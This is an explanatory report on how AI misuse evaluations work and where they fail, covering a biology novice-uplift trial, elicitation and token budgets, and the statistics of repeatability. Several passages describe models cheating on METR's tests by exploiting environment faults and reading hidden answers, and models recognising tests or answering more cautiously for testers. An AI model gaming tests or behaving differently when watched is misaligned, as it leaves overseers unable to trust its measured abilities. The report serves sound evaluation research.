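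A ratio is also an awkward threshold for a score with a maximum. If people without the model averaged more than 20% of the available marks, the group with the model could not score five times as high, even with perfect plans. A good plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone could carry it out. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Opus 4 anyway, calling them precautionary and provisional.

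*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that policymakers should support precise threat models and experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions, and should not mandate assessments that lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to meet that standard in biology. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial with help from the person who wrote METR's post.

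The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group were allowed to use the internet but not AI, and the 77 in the other were allowed to use both the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using such models before the assignment, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

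Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, molecular cloning and producing the virus.

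In the group with models, four people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. The estimated uplift is therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but the percentages are less informative than they look because so few people succeeded.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | about 14 | about 31 |
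| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | about 9 | about 21 |
| Actual result | 5 | 4 |

The researchers had planned a trial that could detect the difference in the first row. With only five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed at least 13, a success rate about two and a half times as high, for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level on the test they used. If the models had doubled a novice's odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

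The main result rules out a very large benefit but gives little evidence about a moderate one. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this sort. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to considerable help. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%.

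Other measures also suggest that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 53 people with models succeeded and 42 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Many of these stages belong to the same tasks, so the 21 results are not independent, but the pattern would be odd if the models had been useless.

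### Why novices failed with models that pass the exam

Models that beat most virologists in written tests failed to turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial's low numbers explain part of this discrepancy, since it could easily have missed a real benefit, but they can't explain all of it. Forecasters expected more than twice as many successes with models as without, and far more successes in both groups than there were. A tool with a virologist's practical judgement should have helped more than 4 out of 77 people complete the core tasks, regardless of how the other group did.

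A popular explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills that nobody can learn from text. Participants' opinions partly support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if a technique is easier to copy after seeing it. On this view, a rise in exam scores is little cause for worry, because the exam never tested what stops novices.

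The trial also contains evidence against that view. The researchers expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

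The best evidence on what went wrong comes from the participants' conversations and notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined these for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, concentrating on the cloning task. Participants in that task had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before doing anything by hand. Choosing the pieces is computer work that a good model ought to be able to help with.

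Only 29 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had suggested that almost all of them did, because 56 had asked for the correct materials. Since only 12 made the correct products, most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill. But many people had requested both right and wrong pieces, and according to their notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method of assembly. The 12 successes are 41% of the people with a workable plan, compared with 21% of the 56 who requested the correct materials.

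The models often gave wrong answers to a question that required no manual skill, so bad advice was a large part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have spotted the mistakes.

The 41% figure may overstate how well the other participants would have done with the right materials, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more able in other ways. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed, so poor technique or bad luck may also have mattered. SecureBio also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which gives it some interest in showing that the laboratory result does not discredit benchmarks. SecureBio's count is still more convincing than the original one, because it is based on what people actually used.

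It also shows what the exam missed. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting experiments, but many of these novices went wrong earlier, when choosing what to put into one. A high score was never good evidence that a model could make those choices. ABC-Bench's task of designing DNA pieces is closer to that step, and agents did well on it. However, the agents had software tools and worked alone, whereas the novices typed questions into a chat window and had to judge the answers. Limited skill with the models may also have held the novices back, since 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users, so using the models more may not have helped.

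If model mistakes were a large part of what held participants back, newer models could change the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which is reasonable but untested. Only another laboratory trial with current models could test it, because correct advice about one step does not show that a novice would complete the whole sequence.

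Even a larger trial of the same kind would cover only one threat model. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because experts are likely to become dangerous with AI's help sooner and matter more for the worst outcomes. In its post, METR also calls for trials with experts, but expects them to be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are creating something new than when they are following an established procedure. Teams like the one described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, well funded but lacking one rare specialist, are therefore among the hardest to test.

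A trial's result does not by itself show how much the risk outside the trial changes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had collected the predictions for the trial, asked its forecasters what a larger effect would mean. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This suggests they thought much of the extra skill would never lead to extra harm. But their estimate is a judgement, and their forecasts of the trial itself had been well off.

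### Recorded misuse as a check

Real attacks could in principle supply the missing outcomes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people made a handful of important decisions. Claude's output also contained errors, such as supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

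This case supports the idea that cyber tests measure skills used in real attacks, since the campaign involved much the same activities as AISI's range, The Last Ones. It also shows how a test could clear a dangerous model. AISI has run several models from 2025 on the range, and none finished it. A law that restricted only models able to finish the range alone would have let through a model that spies were already using with some success. The spies did not need the model to work alone, and with thirty targets, their campaign could succeed even if most of the attacks failed.

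The case can't show how much uplift Claude provided. A state-backed group has other tools and skilled staff, and nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations it would have broken into without Claude. The record of such cases is also incomplete, and the gaps are hard to correct for, because companies can report only the misuse they notice and choose to disclose.

There is even less evidence in biology. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, citing a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, describes ChatGPT users who asked about making and spreading biological weapons. Experts who reviewed the conversations judged some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with only school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the police, and no US law required it to disclose the queries.

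Those conversations are evidence that safeguards had failed, but they are poor evidence of uplift, because a log contains what people asked and not what they could have done with the answer. The experts' verdict is like an exam mark, and the laboratory trial showed that an answer can look easy to follow and still be far from a working experiment.

For biology, then, laboratory trials have to provide most of the evidence that accident records provide for cars. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that such trials would be the strongest evidence of biological risk from AI, but argues that cheaper tests are still useful as weaker evidence. METR's post proposes that developers run benchmarks on every model and that researchers run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the benchmark scores still track the danger.

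Time and staff are bigger obstacles to this than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so under this plan they would release some models before any trial had checked the relevant benchmarks. METR's post accepts this for models whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, if misuse in the meantime is unlikely, but not for releases that nobody can reverse, which include open-weight models.

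## Elicitation: does the test find all that the model can do?

Even a test of the right skill can underestimate a model. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but one that fails might succeed with different instructions, better tools or more time. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability. A regulator deciding whether a release is safe needs an upper bound, the most that anyone will get out of the model. Elicitation means drawing out as much of the model's ability as possible, so that the score is not far below its true capability.

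Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20, yet a criminal who ran it 20 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 straight failures. These figures apply only to repeats of the same set-up, and an attacker may have a better one.

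*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can't establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out the model's best performance. In its main example, a test greatly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

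Barnett and Thiergart were less pessimistic about misuse than about AI systems that act on their own. An ability that no human can draw out of a model is no use to a human attacker, so testers only need to find more than attackers will. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. But Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important abilities or overlooked some kinds of attack. They expected testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are secret. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, testers lose most of their advantage.

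A model's failure on a misuse test can therefore be evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends on how hard the testers tried compared with the attackers they have in mind. A law would need to require more than "a test", because the same model can score very differently on a cursory test and a thorough one.

### What moves the score

Much elicitation work is mundane. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff first run a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the main set, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs in all. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the staff from tuning the harness to the tasks that count. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

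The number of attempts matters most when an attacker can tell which attempt worked. If a model finds a working exploit in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts will produce at least one about 65% of the time, and the attacker can run each candidate to see whether it works. A biology novice who gets ten different answers about a failed experiment may have no quick way to pick out the right one.

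The computing budget has become very important in cyber tests. Testers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, explains that a low limit used to do little harm, because many models got stuck early and wasted the extra tokens. Since November 2025, new models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

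AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses this in time horizons. An 80% time horizon of 2 hours means that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the most like a serious attack. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, even Mythos Preview would have looked incapable of it.

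A test with a token limit also underestimates newer models by more, because they gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that kept the same limit for years would underestimate each generation by more than the last.

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000 at that average. A regulator could easily afford that, and almost any criminal could afford a single attempt. But costs climb steeply for hard tasks, because each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by only about the same number of percentage points.

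These results may not carry over to biology. AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A model that advises on a laboratory experiment gets no feedback until somebody runs the experiment. A rule about token budgets that suits cyber tests would therefore probably miss what limits a model's performance on a biology test.

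Refusals also lower a model's score, and further training can raise it. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can train a model to show an ability only if they have examples of it, so this works for known types of software flaw but not for types nobody has discovered.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR was mainly interested in AI systems acting on their own, but the same difficulty could arise in any misuse test where a model works alone on a computer.

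The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

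| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each way of handling runs with cheating has a flaw. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

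METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but METR based the conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the test it had set out to run.

If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be unrestricted under METR's standard method but restricted under both alternatives. The legislature or regulator would therefore have to decide beforehand how to count cheating.

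In tests for cyber misuse, it seems wrong to treat every cheating attempt as a plain failure, because much of hacking is finding and using weaknesses that a system's designers did not intend. A test environment may be much easier to break into than a bank, so cheating does not prove that a model could attack a bank. But testers should report it separately as possible evidence of hacking skill. METR believes that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

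### Tests that run out of hard tasks

The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are also beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. In May 2026, METR warned on its published chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this requires both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain that can show where its ability ends. METR had only about 230 tasks, according to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, and none was longer than 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation to nine times the length of the longest task.

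The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR also found that reasonable alternatives to the curve it used would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

AISI hit the same ceiling with its narrow cyber tasks. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit and a simple harness, knowing that both would understate the models' abilities, because the limited scores could at least be compared with one another. AISI later published the 14-hour estimate for a budget of 50 million tokens, but an estimate so close to the ceiling is necessarily rough.

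Although that choice is sensible for tracking progress, it is a poor one for clearing a model for release. A regulator needs to know what a model can do with a realistic budget, even if the model then solves nearly every task.

A legal test can still work despite a ceiling. If the threshold is 8 hours and the test works well up to 16, a model that reaches the ceiling has clearly crossed the threshold, and nobody needs to know by how much. The ceiling is a problem when the threshold is above it, or when a regulator wants to know whether a new model is much more dangerous than one already on sale.

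The obvious remedy is to set harder tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Models are less likely to reach the maximum score on tasks like this, but a person has to mark them, which is slower than an automatic check and more open to disagreement.

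### Models that recognise a test

Testers' usual assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use has become less safe. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that, during an experimental training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

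In a February 2026 progress report, METR described models' recognition that they are being tested as already a significant challenge for tests of what a model tends to do, and a possible one for tests of what it can do. Refusing is a tendency, so the clearest risk for misuse testing is in tests of safeguards.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. If a model is more cautious with testers than with the public, its safeguards will look stronger in tests than they are.

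Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models this is "no longer visible". A tester who sees fewer mentions of being tested can't tell whether the model recognises tests less often or has stopped writing down that it does.

None of these findings includes a measured drop in a dangerous skill. If a model underperformed for everyone, this would hold back criminals as well as testers, at least until somebody found a way around the underperformance. The danger for a misuse test is a model that performs worse for testers than for attackers. METR has improved its automatic monitoring for deliberate underperformance, and further training may bring out a known skill that a model is not showing.

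Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers should also sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests to it that it is being watched. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use do not let testers anticipate new problems. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs evidence before the public has used the model, so such samples are better suited to checking the decision afterwards.

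### How much effort to require

A law could require a minimum amount of elicitation. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are found by raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the result as a lower bound and wants testers to publish the whole curve of score against budget. Readers can then at least tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little elicitation.

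However, scores may not level off as the token budget grows. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on simulated attacks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A rule requiring testers to continue until the score stops rising could keep them testing indefinitely on the models for which a decision matters most.

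Cost is a more practical basis for deciding when to stop testing. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. A regulator could compare that figure with what an attacker can afford, and require testers to spend at least as much as the attackers in the threat model would. The cost per success will go out of date as computing gets cheaper.

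*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation require developers to state and justify every assumption behind their tests, and to stop development if they cannot. An assumption that no attacker will spend more than $1,000 per attempt, for example, is easy to challenge once it is in writing. A regulator would still have the hard job of judging whether a justification is good enough.

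The regulator could also build in a safety margin by setting the legal threshold well below the level of capability it fears, so that a test that misses something still gives warning. The size of the margin is hard to choose. AISI's estimate rose sevenfold when only the budget changed, so a margin of two or three times would not have covered the effect of that one setting. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder one meant to give warning, or develop fully between two tests. AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at a fixed budget. At that rate they would grow almost sixfold in a year, and a developer that tested annually could use up a fourfold margin before the next test.

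Retesting a model after release would reveal gains from better tools and cheaper computing. For instance, a second test of GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime's software would have corrected the 5% figure. But attackers can use a new tool as soon as testers can, and a thorough test takes weeks. For an open model, a retest can do little more than warn defenders.

### Can testers try too hard?

A test can also overstate the danger. Expert testers with a model that never refuses, a purpose-built harness and a large budget may get results that no real offender would. The novices in the Active Site trial, for example, got far less out of the models than one would expect from the models' exam scores. A law based only on the models' best scores would have treated those novices as far more dangerous than they turned out to be.

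The objection is weaker for cyberattacks. According to AISI, the gains from a larger token budget required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", since anyone can pay for more tokens. Better harnesses take skill to build, but one skilled person can write the software and share it with thousands of others. In biology, the user also has to do laboratory work, and a tester can't remove that obstacle by improving the software.

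The right amount of effort therefore depends on the threat model. To judge the danger from amateurs, testers should use the tools that amateurs can download now or will soon be able to, and in biology they should include real amateurs. To judge the danger from a well-funded team, they should build special tools and train the model further. A regulator could ask for both results. If a model is dangerous only in the hands of a well-funded team, the developer might still sell it widely while checking for such customers. The developer of an open model cannot check who uses it, so only the result from the test with the greatest effort gives much reassurance.

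## Repeatability: would another tester get the same result?

Two testers who put equal effort into the same model can still report different scores. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. The testers may also have given the model different tools, instructions or time. If some of the questions have wrong answer keys, the testers can even agree on a score that is wrong. A developer that cannot release a model because of one laboratory's score will demand a second test, so lawmakers need to know roughly how far apart two honest testers' scores can be.

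### Chance

AISI's results on its cyber range The Last Ones show how much room ten attempts leave for luck. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, gives the true success rates that fit such a result:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate from about 31% to 83%.

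If a law restricted any model that finishes the range more than half the time, neither result would show which side of the line the model is on, because both intervals contain 50%. The scores of 6 and 3 out of ten are also weak evidence that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version probably was better, since it was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, and AISI noted that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates.

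More attempts narrow the intervals. This is what they would look like if the observed shares stayed at 30% and 60%:

| Attempts | 95% interval at 30% | 95% interval at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 19% to 44% | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | just over 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 24% to 37% | 53% to 67% |

About 25 attempts would put the 30% result clearly below the line, and about 100 would put the 60% result clearly above it. Those figures are optimistic, because a model with a true rate of 60% will often score less than 60% in 100 attempts. To have an 80% chance of a clear answer, a tester would need about 50 attempts if the true rate is 30% and nearly 200 if it is 60%. At a true rate of 52%, the tester would need about 5,000 attempts, so some models will always be too close to the line to classify.

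*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, gives a general method for larger tests. It treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. This formula is simpler than the Wilson interval but needs a large n. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives a standard error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs up to 28%.

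Miller also splits the uncertainty into two parts, one from the model's randomness on each question and one from the choice of questions. Repeated attempts reduce only the first. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Four attempts per question then halve the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a test of 100 questions, four attempts at each would reduce the standard error from 5 percentage points to about 3.5. Asking 400 questions once each would reduce it to 2.5 with the same total number of attempts.

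The Last Ones, a cyber range, is a single network, so 200 attempts would show quite precisely how often a model completes that one attack but very little about how it would do on other companies' networks. A regulator who cares about company networks in general would learn more from ten attempts at each of 20 ranges, although ranges are much harder to build than exam questions.

Questions that share material cause a similar problem. If ten questions concern the same experiment, an AI model may get all ten wrong because of one mistake about that experiment, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. NIST's report AI 800-3 proposes a more elaborate statistical model, which distinguishes an AI model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar ones. In many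 cases, this statistical model measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't fully remove chance from the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies, notes that outputs still vary at temperature zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the score depend more on which questions the tester chose.

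### Different set-ups

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material that a model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test.

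ARC-AGI-3 is not a misuse test, but the harness affects scores on misuse tests too, as the Naptime project showed with GPT-4 Turbo. If a law set a threshold at 80% on a test that behaved like ARC-AGI-3, the model would be restricted when tested with one harness but not with the other. Extra runs would not help, because they would only make each score more precise.

Smaller differences between tests are easier to miss. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, after changing the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. OpenAI reasonably wanted a harder and more realistic test, but anyone who compared o3's score with results from the published benchmark would be comparing two different tests.

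Two testers may not be testing quite the same model. Companies that host a model sometimes reduce the amount of text it can handle or compress its weights to save computing, and either change can weaken it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests a small trial first, to check that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. Testers should investigate any large discrepancy. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but testers should look just as hard for bugs when the scores agree, because looking only when they disagree will push their results towards the developer's.

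Results also vary with the wording of instructions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study, co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor, of more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. AI agents often coped well when a service they relied on crashed, yet failed when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which in this study includes consistency between runs, barely improved. Testers therefore shouldn't expect the variation to disappear as models get better.

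A misuse test can still be useful when different set-ups produce different scores, because each score is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If one competent tester gets 60%, another gets 85%, and neither has made a mistake, the second score is better evidence of the danger, and averaging the two would understate it.

Taking the highest score would reward luck, though. If five laboratories each give a model ten attempts at a range that it finishes 30% of the time, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will see six or more successes. A regulator should use the early results to choose the best set-up, then run that set-up again and count only the new attempts.

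In its guidance, the network applies the same principle to questions. It advises testers to keep the questions they tune on separate from the ones they score, as METR does with its practice tasks, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. This makes the score on a small test less precise. If a tester keeps 25 of 100 questions for scoring, the standard error at a score of 50% doubles from 5 points to 10. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that very large tests need a smaller share for tuning, but many specialist biology tests have only a few hundred questions.

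### Faulty questions

Repeating a test can't reveal a wrong answer key, because every tester who uses the key will make the same error. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic checks for whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had checks that rejected correct solutions.

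OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data, which tends to raise scores. The two faults don't cancel out neatly because they affect different problems and models. Epoch AI describes the audit in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of its own benchmark FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Mathematics problems usually have a definite answer that others can check. There is little reason to expect fewer errors in biology answer keys that nobody has audited, since experts may disagree about why an experiment failed.

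In a misuse test, checks that reject correct answers are more dangerous than checks that accept wrong ones. Suppose a law restricts any model that solves 90% of a set of hacking tasks, and the set has the same share of faulty checks as SWE-bench Verified. A model that can do every task might score only 84%, and every laboratory that repeated the test could get the same score and wrongly conclude that the model was safe to release. If the checks accept wrong answers, the law may restrict a harmless model.

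OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing. This is an efficient way to find checks that are too strict, but it would miss most checks that are too lenient, because models pass those. A regulator could require testers to review every task that the best models fail and a random sample of those they pass. This review matters more as scores rise, because faulty questions make up a growing share of the apparent failures.

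### When governments ran the same tests

The best evidence on how far competent testers disagree comes from the network of government institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the first exercise, institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results for two public benchmarks:

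| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after corrections | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than five points at first. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found two causes. They had set different limits on how long the model could reason, and their software picked the final answer out of the text in different ways. After the corrections, the same model's apparent error rate in Singapore's test fell from about 10% to under 4%.

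The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the US institute let it reason before answering and spent extra time improving the prompts. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's, though nobody had made a mistake. The UK reported an uncertainty of ±0.4 points and the US ±0.3. These error bars allowed for chance but not for the much larger effect of the set-up, so either score on its own would have looked very precise.

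These were easy tests of a single model, with short questions and known answers. Later exercises were closer to misuse. In the second, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) compared AI graders with human graders and examined whether the language of a test changed its results. The third tested AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

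*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes designed the part on fraud and leaks. Some existing tests used a language model to imitate the tools an agent calls, such as an email program. The imitations gave different outputs from run to run, so the institutes wrote fixed tools by hand. This made the test more consistent but less realistic. Two AI judges then assessed each agent's actions, and people checked them.

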